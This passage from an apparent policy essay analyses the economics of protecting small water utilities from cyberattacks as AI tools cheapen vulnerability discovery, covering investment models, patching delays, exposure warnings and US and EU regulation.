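It is harder to tell how far the search has got elsewhere, because nobody knows how many flaws exist. Researchers can estimate the total from how often independent searches find the same flaw. If two searches find 100 flaws each and have ten in common, each has found about a tenth of the total, which is then about 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite earlier research, which they call inconclusive, suggesting that attackers had rarely found the same flaws as defenders. If so, the search would still have been at the stage where extra effort helps attackers. AI agents may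 have changed this since, and overlap between two AI tools may mean only that they search in the same way.

According to the essay on Mythos in Schneier on Security, the advantage will go to "the defense eventually, probably", especially in systems that are easy to patch and check, such as phones, web browsers and major internet services. The outlook is less hopeful for cars, electrical transformers and other connected equipment, and the essay says there may be a few years of constant hacks before defenders gain the advantage. A controller installed this year might stay in service much longer than that.

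### How long does a head start last?

Keeping a powerful model from the public gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have anything comparable. How much this helps depends on how long the delay lasts and how much defenders repair during it.

Mythos Preview gave defenders a short head start over attackers willing to use a commercial model. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), AISI had found by May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was comparable. A security company had also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports that people had used Mythos itself without permission. Companies that host generally available models can still limit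 attackers by refusing requests and banning users.

Open-weight models remove that last control. The best ones AISI tested were only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. Developers can try to limit misuse by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data, but people who have the weights can train the model on it later.

Whether the head start is one month or seven matters a great deal to a company that installs patches. If a maker takes two weeks to write a patch and the owner takes 43 days to install it, Verizon's median for flaws already under attack, the repair takes about eight weeks, which is too long for a one-month head start but well within seven months. A utility that never patches and replaces its controllers only every 15 years would replace about 4% of them in seven months.

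Systems that nobody patches may even be in more danger when defenders' head start ends. By then, defenders have published many of the flaws they found, and attackers have a capable model to study them with. The National Academies expect limits on model access to buy some time but not to last, and conclude that long-term security will depend more on resilience.

Restricting a model also keeps out many defenders. A large software company may get early access, but the contractor who looks after pumps across a rural county probably will not. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* criticises the US government for prioritising restrictions over help for critical infrastructure, and calls for existing government bodies to give operators AI tools, services and guidance as soon as possible. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly recommends that local operators, as well as governments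 and companies, watch for flaws and repair them quickly. With an AI tool, a utility with three staff could find many more flaws in its own systems, but to fix more of them it would also need someone to install patches, or to fit a gateway where no patch exists.

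## When does it pay an owner to act?

Protecting a system pays the owner when it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose that an attack would cost a small utility $200,000 in repairs, overtime and lost revenue, and that a gateway in front of its pump controller costs $3,000 a year and removes 80% of the risk. If the chance of a successful attack is 0.5% a year, the gateway saves the utility an average of

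0.005 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $800

a year, so a careful manager turns it down. If cheap probing raises the chance to 5%, the gateway saves $8,000 a year and is worth buying. The two sides balance at a chance of about 1.9%.

Now suppose the same attack does another $2 million of harm to the town, through closed businesses, bottled water and patients moved out of the hospital. (All these figures are invented.)

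| Yearly chance of a successful attack | Gateway saves the utility | Gateway saves the utility and town together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | $320 | $3,520 |
| 0.5% | $800 | $8,800 |
| 2% | $3,200 | $35,200 |
| 5% | $8,000 | $88,000 |

At 0.5%, the gateway's total value to everyone was already almost three times its price. The utility was therefore underinvesting before AI agents existed, even though its manager had calculated correctly.

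An owner's real chance of being attacked is hard to estimate. In July 2026, attackers targeted 100 or more exposed systems, equal to roughly 0.2% of the number of US community water systems. Some of those attacks did little harm, and July may have been unusual. The chance also depends heavily on exposure. If 1,000 systems were exposed, each had about a 10% chance of being targeted, and the rest had a much lower chance. A manager who doesn't know about the contractor's modem will use the 0.2% figure and reject the gateway, so finding out whether a system is exposed can matter more than refining any other number in the calculation.

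The loss is just as uncertain. CSIS lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline and $15 million from the casino operator Caesars, both large companies, and expects that an attack could bankrupt a small one. An owner who would be bankrupted by an attack has no financial reason to consider losses beyond what the business is worth, which makes underinvestment worse.

### Harm to other people

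When a decision imposes a cost on people who didn't make it, economists call that cost an externality. Anderson and Moore's 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, compares insecure computers to air pollution and traffic congestion, because the people who connect them do not bear the full consequences. Someone might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack a company's website.

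Anderson and Moore also compare US banks with British banks, which could more easily pass the cost of fraud on to customers. US banks had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally insist that their cash machines were secure and blame the customer. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. A utility could similarly buy a good gateway and neglect it if nobody there is held responsible for the harm to the town.

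How much one owner's carelessness endangers others depends on how their systems are connected. Anderson and Moore give the example of a medieval city in which each family guards a stretch of the wall, so the city's safety depends on the laziest family. Water systems are mostly separate, so one town's bad password does not usually endanger the next town's pumps. But if one contractor has remote access to thirty towns' systems, a careless employee of that contractor could expose them all, whatever each town spends on its own security.

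Externalities can also lead owners to spend too much. Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount* that when attackers choose the most rewarding target, one owner's defences partly divert them to other owners. Owners then spend too much on outdoing each other and too little on sharing information about attacks, which would help them all. Bono bases this argument on standard economics and does not derive it from the paper's model.

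The argument that owners overspend on protection because it diverts attacks to their neighbours applies to attackers who have to choose their targets. If attempts are so cheap that an attacker tries every system, the next town would be attacked anyway, and a utility that protects itself does its neighbours no harm. Cheap probing therefore weakens this argument. The case for sharing information remains, since a utility that reports an attack may help others stop the same one.

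Many owners act only after an attack. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to increase their security spending sharply after a breach. Equifax, which missed one old application when it patched, later had to spend at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements, according to CSIS.

### How much is worth spending?

The gateway is a yes-or-no choice, but an owner can often decide how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed the standard model for this. Let *t* be the chance that someone attempts an attack, *v* the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *λ* the loss if it does. The expected loss without further spending is *v·t·λ*. If the owner spends *z*, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the owner's net gain is

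[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] · *t·λ* − *z*

Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the owner should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of the function *S* and found that, in both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss.

A simple case from one of the families shows why the share is so low. Suppose that spending *h* halves the risk, spending 2*h* cuts it to a third, and so on. If *E* is the expected loss without any spending, the owner's total cost is *z* + *E*/(1 + *z*/*h*), which is lowest when

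*z* = √(*E·h*) − *h*

If *E* is no larger than *h*, the owner should spend nothing. Otherwise, the best amount to spend is at most 25% of the expected loss, and it reaches that share when *E* is four times *h*.

Suppose *h* is $2,000 for the utility in the example. At a 0.5% yearly chance of attack, its expected loss is $1,000, so it should spend nothing. At 5%, its expected loss is $10,000 and it should spend about $2,470. If it also counted the harm to the town, it should spend about $2,690 at 0.5% and $12,830 at 5%. A utility that counts only its own losses would therefore spend nearly $2,690 once the chance reached 5%, but the best amount for the utility and town together would by then be almost five times that.

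The 37% is an upper limit on spending, not a recommended budget, and it applies to the expected loss rather than the full amount at stake. If an owner has a 0.5% chance of losing $200,000 in a given year, the expected loss is $1,000 and the limit is $368 for that year.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the weakest system is not always the best one to spend money on. In their second family, very weak systems are extremely expensive to improve. In one example, the owner should spend nothing if an attempt's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%. For a controller that accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, that chance is close to 100%. Under this model, an owner can therefore be justified in leaving the most vulnerable equipment alone, at least when they can only improve it gradually.

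### Exceptions to the 37% rule

Owners often can't buy security in small increments. At a yearly chance of 2%, the utility's expected loss is $4,000. The gateway reduces that by $3,200 and costs $3,000, so it is worth buying even though its price is 75% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their ceiling assumes an owner who already has some security and can add to it without a fixed cost. A utility with three staff may be starting from nothing. If the fixed cost is large enough, the best choice can be to spend nothing.

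The ceiling does not hold for every smooth function either. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found examples that meet all the original conditions but where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, it can approach 100%. These examples build on measures that can remove a threat completely for a fixed sum. If every dollar removed the same amount of risk until none was left at $9,000, an owner with an expected loss of $10,000 should spend all $9,000.

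Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, but real attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much to invest and finds that a rational defender may need to spend as much as the entire potential loss.

Gordon and Loeb say in their paper that they did not intend the model to cover public assets or catastrophic losses, because it assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average losses. This is the exception that matters most for water. A town may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing its water for a month.

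### What patching takes

Organisations are slow to patch even the flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon found that the more than 13,000 organisations it studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of such flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations partly fixed another 58% and did nothing about the remaining 16% (Blizine, 2026). The median presumably covers only the flaws they fully fixed, since they left most unfinished.

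The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for this work. Its account, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. A separate study by the ratings company Moody's found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The gap between 43 and 87 days may exist because the studies covered different organisations or defined a complete repair differently.

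Some flaws stay open much longer. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that between 86% and 97% of the serious open flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. A count of open flaws leaves out those already fixed, so these figures don't show that firms rarely patch. Suppose a firm gets ten new flaws a month, fixes nine within a week and never fixes the tenth. After three years it will have about 36 flaws it never fixed, and nearly nine in ten of its open flaws will be over 90 days old, even though it fixed 90% of all its flaws promptly.

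Owners often leave flaws open on purpose. In a survey of 1,300 security leaders by Chainguard, which sells secure software components, 66% of those at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said they knowingly left serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes. At companies with under $250 million, 27% did. The IT Nerd (2026), in *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*, reports that large companies blamed disruption to operations (48%) and competing business priorities (46%), while 59% of smaller ones had trouble testing patches. The gap may exist because smaller companies know about fewer of their flaws, rather than because they patch more.

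Many flaws in water equipment have no patch. Udinmwen puts the share at 42%, a figure that appears to come from an index by the security company Securin. The index covers 236 suppliers and lists almost twice as many flaws as public records do, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Study finds water-sector equipment has far more flaws than public records show* (2026). Attackers have used 20 flaws in the index that CISA's catalogue omits, so a utility that patches only what is in the catalogue will miss some of the most urgent ones.

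A utility does not have to fix everything. Securin, which sells help with choosing what to fix, tracked 1,935 flaws affecting water and wastewater systems in August and had confirmed attacks on 43 of them, about 2%. Any one utility would own only some of the affected products. Securin found that attackers usually entered through internet-facing equipment, such as firewalls and remote-access services, rather than through the pumps' controllers. At a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, state-backed intruders got in through an unpatched firewall and stayed for more than 300 days. An owner with little time should therefore probably start with internet-facing equipment.

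Someone still has to do the work, and Securin concludes that hiring could never cover all the utilities that lack security staff. Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, reports that a charitable project began seeking grants in August to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. In the gateway example, $3,000 a year has to cover the gateway itself, an installer and someone to keep it up to date.

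### Which protection lasts?

A measure that only makes each attempt less likely to work loses much of its effect when attackers keep trying. Suppose each attempt on a system has a 1% chance of success and a measure cuts that to 0.2%. If attempts are independent, the yearly chances are:

| Attempts a year | Without the measure | With the measure | Share of risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 80% |
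| 52 | 41% | 10% | 76% |
| 365 | 97% | 52% | 47% |

The measure would still be well worth $3,000 a year against daily attempts, since it prevents an average of about $91,000 in losses. But the utility would still have roughly an even chance of a successful attack each year. Repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so the measure's effectiveness may decline less than calculated. A measure that completely closes a way in would not become less effective as attempts increase.

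**Patching** closes a flaw completely, but new ones keep appearing. If a device has two serious new flaws a year and its owner takes 43 days to patch each one, it is open for up to 86 days a year. An attacker who visits on one random day has a 24% chance of finding it open, and one who visits weekly is certain to find it open at some point. Even if the owner patches each flaw in five days, a weekly visitor has a 92% chance of finding at least one flaw open. These figures assume the attacker can use each flaw as soon as it becomes public. Securin's median time to exploitation for exploited water-sector flaws is 11 days, so an owner who patches within a week will often finish in time. Patching doesn't fix a factory password or a flaw that has no patch.

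**Disconnection** is the most reliable defence, because an outsider cannot probe a controller that has no route to the internet. It also works on equipment that nobody can patch. It fails if an intruder reaches the controller from inside the office network, or if a contractor fits another modem. Persistent probing can find a modem that is connected even briefly, so someone has to keep checking that the system is still offline.

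The cost of disconnecting a pump is mostly the cost of the visits that the connection made unnecessary. If each visit costs $30 in time and fuel, daily visits cost $10,950 a year. If disconnection removes 95% of the risk and the yearly chance of a loss is 5%, it saves the utility an average of $9,500 a year. That is less than the visits cost, so the utility would do better to keep the connection and buy the gateway. If one visit a week is enough, disconnection costs $1,560 a year and pays for itself once the yearly chance of a loss reaches about 0.8%. Disconnecting a tank that rarely needs attention could therefore make sense at a much lower risk than disconnecting a busy pumping station.

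**Replacement** swaps a device that can't be patched for one that can, but someone has to keep patching it. A new controller that costs $30,000 to buy, install and test costs $2,000 a year if it lasts 15 years, which is less than the gateway. But the utility has to pay the $30,000 up front. If the installer connects the new controller to the same modem and nobody updates it, persistent probing will find its flaws as they appear. Replacement makes most sense when the old controller was already due to be replaced, or when the utility also changes how the controller is connected.

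Owners can also reduce the loss from an attack instead of the chance of one. A spare controller with its settings already loaded might cut that loss from $200,000 to $100,000. If the chance of an attack is 5% a year, the spare saves an average of $5,000 a year, however the intruder gets in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* supports spending more on recovery as attacks become cheaper to carry out. In its model, when attacks are expensive enough, existing defences deter them and the defender buys nothing more. At a much lower cost of attack, the defender does best by paying both to find flaws and to respond to break-ins. At half that lower cost, it does best by putting all its extra money into response, which makes its total costs 38% lower than if it could pay only to find flaws.

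The timing of spending matters too, because attacks come in clusters. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to attacks that make further attacks more likely and to defences that lose value with age. In the extended model, owners do significantly better if they adjust their spending as attacks arrive than if they fix it in advance. A utility that disconnected its controllers when it heard about the first attacks in Minnesota would be doing this, but a utility that has to wait for next year's budget could not.

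### Would insurance change the decision?

Insurers could charge more to cover neglected systems. If the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss is 0.5%, covering it should cost about $1,000 a year plus the insurer's expenses. At 5%, it should cost about $10,000 plus expenses. If the insurer takes $8,000 off for a utility with a gateway, the manager has the same incentive to buy one as before, without having to estimate the chance of an attack. The insurer would have to check that the gateway stays in use. Without a discount, insurance makes neglect more attractive, because the insurer pays for the damage either way.

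Anderson and Moore describe cyber-insurance as underdeveloped and underused, partly because one flaw can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 utilities, each with a 5% chance of a $200,000 loss each year. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely see more than 75. If all 1,000 utilities depend on the same contractor's setup, it may have no claims for 19 years and then $200 million in claims in a single week. The average annual loss is the same, but the insurer has to keep far more money in reserve and charge higher premiums to cover that. AI agents could worsen this problem if they let attackers hit many different systems in the same week.

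That account dates from 2006, so it doesn't show what insurers charged or required of their customers in 2025 and 2026. If insurers raised prices specifically for owners with exposed or end-of-life equipment, that would suggest they expect more attacks on neglected systems. A general price increase would be weaker evidence, since it could also reflect larger ransoms or a few years of high losses.

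Even accurately priced insurance would correct only part of the underinvestment. A policy that covers the utility's $200,000 loss gives the insurer no reason to consider the town's $2 million loss. At a chance of 0.5%, the insurer would take at most $800 off the premium for installing the gateway, and the manager would still decide against buying it.

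## What works when the owner does not act?

When neither self-interest nor an insurer's discount persuades an owner to protect a system, someone else has to act, and the best-tested approach is to warn the owner. In the more successful trials, between 40% and 60% of owners who received a warning fixed the problem. A warning achieves little if nobody knows who owns the system, the utility has no one to do the work, or the manager has decided against it. Phone companies, equipment makers, courts and governments can help in some of these cases, but there is less evidence for their measures, some of which could interrupt the service they are meant to protect.

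### Do warnings work?

Exposure notification means telling operators that their systems are exposed. In an early large trial, described in *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) emailed thousands of organisations about security problems on their networks, including exposed industrial systems. Most organisations did nothing, many of the rest fixed only part of the problem, and repeat warnings did not help.

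Better addresses and paper letters made owners much more likely to fix problems. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021) studied 1,359 operators of German websites that were leaking private files or technical details. They looked up the addresses by hand, randomly assigned operators to get a letter, an email or nothing, and checked the sites every night for a month. Of the operators they warned, 48.9% fixed everything, compared with 4.3% of those they did not warn. Letters worked better than emails (59% against 40%). Oddly, letters that explained how an attacker could use the leak did worse than letters that left this out (52% against 64%).

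Sending 500 letters cost about €400 and took five hours. If letters raised the repair rate by 55 percentage points, each extra repair cost about €1.50, not counting those hours or the time spent looking up addresses. But these problems were easy to fix, often by moving or deleting a file.

The trial closest to the pump station case took place in Japan. Sasaki, Fujita and colleagues (2022), in *Exposed Infrastructures*, phoned the operators of exposed devices that manage equipment at sites such as dams, office buildings and solar plants. When they reached the person in charge, the number of devices they could find later fell by 58%. It fell by 23% when they reached only the organisation's main phone number, and by 13% when they gave no warning. The team did not assign the groups at random. The unwarned group consisted of less important sites and sites whose operators the team could not identify.

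The 58% may also overstate how many devices became safe. One suggested fix was to remove the site's name from the device's web page, and the follow-up scans relied partly on those names. Operators told the team they had removed the name from 46 devices but restricted access to only 26. A device that had only its name removed would count as fixed even though strangers could still reach it, and its owner would be harder to warn next time.

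Phone calls take far more work than letters. The Japanese team had a full-time supervisor, a full-time caller and two part-time staff, and called one operator 21 times. Suppose this amounted to three people for four months at $6,000 a month each, or $72,000. If the calls led to repairs on an extra 45% of the 212 devices whose managers the team reached, each extra repair would have cost about $750, a quarter of the yearly price of the gateway in the earlier example. The owner also has to pay for the repair itself.

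Government schemes have had similar results. Under a pilot that Congress required, CISA warns organisations about exposed flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use. Its regional staff give the warnings by phone or email, according to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)* (2023). Greig's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* reports that they gave 1,754 warnings in 2023, and that recipients patched, protected or disconnected the device in 852 cases (49%). The pilot had no unwarned comparison group, so some of those recipients might have acted anyway.

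CISA also scans more than 7,600 organisations that have signed up for a free service. CISA says they typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. Organisations that volunteer for scanning are probably more willing than most to fix the problems it finds.

The best result for water systems came from a warning sent through EPA and a software maker. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that in October 2024 the company found nearly 400 control screens of US water facilities online. Anyone with a web browser could operate 40 of them and view another 264. Censys expected the utilities to ignore a call from a stranger, so it contacted EPA and the maker of the screens' software instead. The maker's first reply was polite but lukewarm. After EPA contacted it, the maker worked urgently with its customers to add stronger log-ins.

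| Warning | Repaired after a warning | Repaired without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters to German website operators | 59% in a month | 4% |
| Emails to German website operators | 40% in a month | 4% |
| Calls in Japan that reached the person in charge | 58% over several months | 13% |
| Calls in Japan that reached only the main number | 23% over several months | 13% |
| CISA's ransomware warnings | 49% | Not measured |
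| EPA and the maker, for exposed water screens | 58% in about a month, over 90% in seven | Not measured |

The water screens were an unusually favourable case because they all ran one company's software and displayed information about their owners and locations. EPA now scans the whole country for exposed water-system devices under a contract with Censys, according to IT Brew's *A cybersecurity firm uncovered hundreds of exposed national water facilities* (2025). EPA (2026) reports that it found weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and eliminated 350 of those weaknesses.

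CISA thinks its warnings also raise criminals' costs by making them search harder for a vulnerable system. Herley's model supports this up to a point. If an attempt costs $10 and one system in a thousand is viable, the attacker in the earlier example breaks even by choosing at random. If warnings halve the number of viable systems, the attacker has to find them at twice the rate of random choice to break even. But if the cost of an attempt also halves, random choice breaks even again.

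Warnings are also slow compared with persistent probing. Nine days after EPA received the list, 76% of the water screens were still open.

### Owners who are hard to trace

For the 70% of exposed industrial systems on consumer and mobile networks, public records often list only the phone company. Censys calls this the exposure notification gap. The phone company has no authority over how the controller is set up, and a warning sent to it may never reach the utility.

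The gap could make warnings much less useful. If researchers could reach only the owners of the other 30%, and 58% of those acted, warnings would fix about 17% of exposed systems. The actual share should be higher, because researchers can identify some owners in other ways. Many of the Japanese devices were on mobile networks, and Sasaki and colleagues still identified the operators of 66% of them. For 56 devices, though, nobody they spoke to at the organisation had heard of the device. The callers may have contacted the wrong organisation, or the right one may have lost track of its equipment.

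A carrier that cannot change the controller's settings could still forward the warning to the customer it bills. In the United States, CISA has been able since 2021 to subpoena internet providers for the identity of the customer behind a vulnerable system in critical infrastructure. This would often lead to the utility, but the customer on record could also be the contractor who installed the modem and has since gone out of business.

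National response teams, the government bodies that handle security incidents, can also pass on warnings. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three warning campaigns about a flaw in the internet's naming system. The last campaign went to 168 of these teams. Together, the campaigns led to repairs on 98% of the vulnerable domain names but only 54% of the vulnerable servers. One server can handle many names, so a few large operators may account for much of the difference. About 2% of the national teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate.

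### Acting above the owner

Some measures ask less of the owner than a warning does. They differ in which owners they can help:

| Measure | Owner nobody can identify | Owner who cannot pay | Owner who refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | No | If the fix is cheap | Sometimes |
| Carrier blocks incoming connections | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the owner can opt out |
| Maker ships safer products | Only with new equipment | Only with new equipment | Only with new equipment |
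| Court-authorised clean-up | Yes, after an infection | Yes, after an infection | Yes, after an infection |
| Shared services and volunteers | No | Yes | No |
| Legal requirement | No | Only with funding | Yes |

The best evidence on internet providers comes from *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), which studied 1,688 home customers of a European provider. Attackers could use these customers' devices to help flood other people's networks with traffic. The provider quarantined some customers, sending nearly all their web browsing to a page that explained the problem. It only emailed others, and had no capacity to contact the rest. The problem disappeared for 87% of those in quarantine, 76% of those it only emailed, and more than half of those it did not contact. Many of the devices had probably been visible only briefly, so the last figure does not mean that half of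 all customers fix such problems unprompted.

Quarantine did better than email by 11 percentage points, but about 11% of the customers the provider contacted complained about the disruption, and 16% were unwilling to change how they used their device. Quarantine is also riskier for a utility than for a home customer, who can wait a day for the internet to come back. A utility that loses its connection to a pump may not notice that the tank is running dry.

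A carrier could instead block only incoming connections to modems sold for machines, and let the pump keep sending its readings out. The owner would not have to do anything, or even know about the modem. But some operators and contractors rely on incoming connections, so the carrier would need to warn them and let them opt out. It would also have to block more than industrial protocols, since outsiders can reach most of these systems through ordinary services too. EU open-internet rules limit what providers may block, but they allow exceptions to protect networks and customers' equipment. The greater obstacle is probably commercial, because the carrier would have to handle the complaints and most of the benefit would go to others.

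Manufacturers can protect customers by shipping products without a shared factory password. Britain has required this for consumer devices since April 2024. The same change would spread slowly through industrial equipment. If controllers last 15 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, a safer design introduced today will reach half of them after seven and a half years.

Automatic updates would help the many owners who never install patches, but an update at the wrong moment could stop a pump. The maker could reduce that risk by letting the utility choose a maintenance hour or by releasing each update to a few sites first. Neither measure helps with an end-of-life device, because its maker no longer issues updates.

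Courts can allow the authorities to act on equipment without asking the owner first. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious software from hundreds of American home and office routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their attacks. Most of the routers no longer received security updates from their manufacturers. The FBI also blocked them from reconnecting to the hackers, but the old flaw remained, and the block disappeared if the owner restarted the router.

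Critics object to the government changing private equipment without the owner's consent, even with a warrant. A mistake could also break the equipment, and a town could lose its water if a controller fails, whereas a broken home router cuts off its owner's internet connection. The warrants used for these operations cover computers that someone has already attacked, not a pump that is merely easy to break into. Such operations suit large numbers of identical routers much better than a mix of old controllers.

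### Shared services and volunteers

A utility with three staff will probably never employ a security specialist, but it could share one. The largest US scheme for sharing specialists lost its federal support in 2025. The Center for Internet Security's *2025 Year in Review* reports that the organisation paid more than $1 million a month to keep services running for over 19,000 public bodies until it could set up a member-funded version. That is at least $630 a year for each body, much less than our utility's $3,000 gateway. But if members have to pay, the poorest may leave first.

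The water sector's information-sharing centre has very few members. FDD, a Washington think tank that works on national security, attributes this to fees that small operators cannot afford (*7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System*, 2026). A bill in Congress would help pay the fees, but it is stuck in a subcommittee.

Over two years, DEF CON Franklin, an initiative based at the University of Chicago, recruited nearly 450 volunteer experts to work free of charge with utilities in seven states. In August 2026, it and the National Rural Water Association launched a centre through which private security companies will help small utilities watch for threats and flaws. According to *Local water utilities are under cyber attack* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the aim is a package that other water providers can copy. Even if all the volunteers stayed, there would be only about one for every 100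 of the roughly 45,000 small US systems. A volunteer may also be unavailable when a changed setting causes trouble six months later, and utilities have good reason to be careful about whom they let near their pumps.

Paid advisers who travel between utilities may be a better fit. Rural water systems already get help with operations and regulations this way, and the US Department of Agriculture spent a year testing the same approach for security. FDD reports that the advisers completed 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 direct contacts, and that utilities were most willing to take part when someone came in person and used plain language. The House and Senate versions of the Farm Bill both include teams of such advisers.

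The published results mostly count people and visits, so it is hard to say how much safer any of this has made utilities. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, for example, reports that a pilot trained 551 employees and contractors in 27 states and territories. The pilot was meant for small and medium utilities, but roughly equal numbers of small, medium and large ones took part. Voluntary schemes tend to attract organisations with the time to apply. At the end of August, the White House launched a six-month pilot in Texas that offers utilities free help from government and private companies. It should report how many weaknesses the utilities fixed and how many stayed fixed.

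### The US attempt to require more

In March 2023, EPA issued a memo that reinterpreted existing regulations and told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined the case. They argued that EPA had created new duties without the normal rule-making process, and that the costs would fall heavily on small systems. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

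*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) presents this as one of several legal, political and funding obstacles that have slowed stronger requirements. The opponents were not against security as such. The National Rural Water Association was one of the associations that joined the case, and it is now helping to run the new centre for small utilities.

EPA can still require systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies, and it can order repairs in an emergency. Many utilities don't meet even these requirements. McGlinchey's *EPA warns water utilities against cyber attacks*, a law firm's summary, reports that EPA found violations at most of the systems it inspected, including incomplete assessments and plans. Better compliance would not necessarily improve security, because a utility could complete both documents and still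 have an exposed pump.

In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (CyberScoop, October 2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky propose a five-part federal plan that calls for stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for smaller ones, and federal support for both. They consider the Texas pilot well intentioned but think it does not address the underlying causes: poor basic security, EPA's weak authority, and small systems' lack of money and staff.

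Dividing systems by size makes sense because about 450 large and 4,500 medium systems serve most of the population. The government could protect most people by setting demanding rules for just these systems, which are a tenth of the total. Small systems would still attract attackers who want to cause alarm.

A Senate bill, the Water Cyber Shield Act, would set security standards that vary by tier and provide $600 million a year. As a rough estimate, if one travelling adviser can help 50 systems a year, visiting 45,000 small systems every three years would take 300 advisers, who would cost $30 million a year at $100,000 each. A $3,000 gateway for every small system would add $135 million, though many would not need one because they have nothing exposed. The total is just over a quarter of the bill's budget. All the figures except the $600 million and the number of systems are invented, but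 the estimate suggests that the country could afford basic protection for small utilities even when local communities cannot.

Existing grants are much smaller and go to larger systems. In August 2025, the EPA offered about $9 million for security and protection against extreme weather, but only to water systems serving at least 10,000 people.

The water industry would prefer that a new organisation, run with the industry's own experts, write the standards. It warns that EPA would impose the same rules on very different utilities. People who run water systems know better than a regulator which pumps can safely stop for an update, but an industry body may choose standards its members find convenient. FDD notes that the minimum standards would mainly cover utilities serving 3,300 people or more, so this scheme would exclude most small systems too.

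US rules on end-of-life devices are narrower still. In February 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to find and replace unsupported devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls and routers, with deadlines of up to 18 months. The order does not apply to water utilities or anyone else outside those agencies.

### Europe's rules

NIS2, one of two relevant EU laws, is a directive on network security. It requires operators of important services, including drinking water and wastewater, to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for the most important operators is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The directive mostly exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover, so a utility with three employees would usually be exempt.

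Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Most of the fall in Europe's share of exposed industrial systems came from France, Italy and Belgium. Belgium and Italy had their laws in place by the end of 2024, but France still did not a year later. French operators may have prepared early, or something else may have caused the fall, so the fall is at most suggestive evidence that the directive worked.

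Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027, new products must have secure default settings, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or longer if the product is expected to stay in use longer.

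These later requirements will not cover equipment on sale before that date unless someone substantially modifies it, so the pump station's old controller would be exempt. The act generally calls for automatic updates, but its preamble makes an exception for industrial settings, where an update could interfere with operations. The exception is sensible for safety, but a small utility would still need someone to install the patches.

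### Should a utility that cannot pay have to comply?

Requirements without funding can make a poor utility worse off. If it has to choose between filing a compliance report and fixing a leaking water main, it may choose the report because the report has a deadline. A fine would not help, since the customers who face the danger would pay it through their bills. Strict enforcement could also make utilities afraid to let an adviser look at their systems, even though they seem to respond best to personal visits. A rule also does nothing about a modem the utility doesn't know it has.

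How much this matters depends on the requirement. In an average small US community system, which serves about 570 people, a gateway costing $3,000 a year would come to about $5 a person, which most towns could manage. In a village of 50 people, it would come to $60 a person. A new $30,000 controller would have to be paid for all at once, at $53 a person in the average small system and $600 a person in the village.

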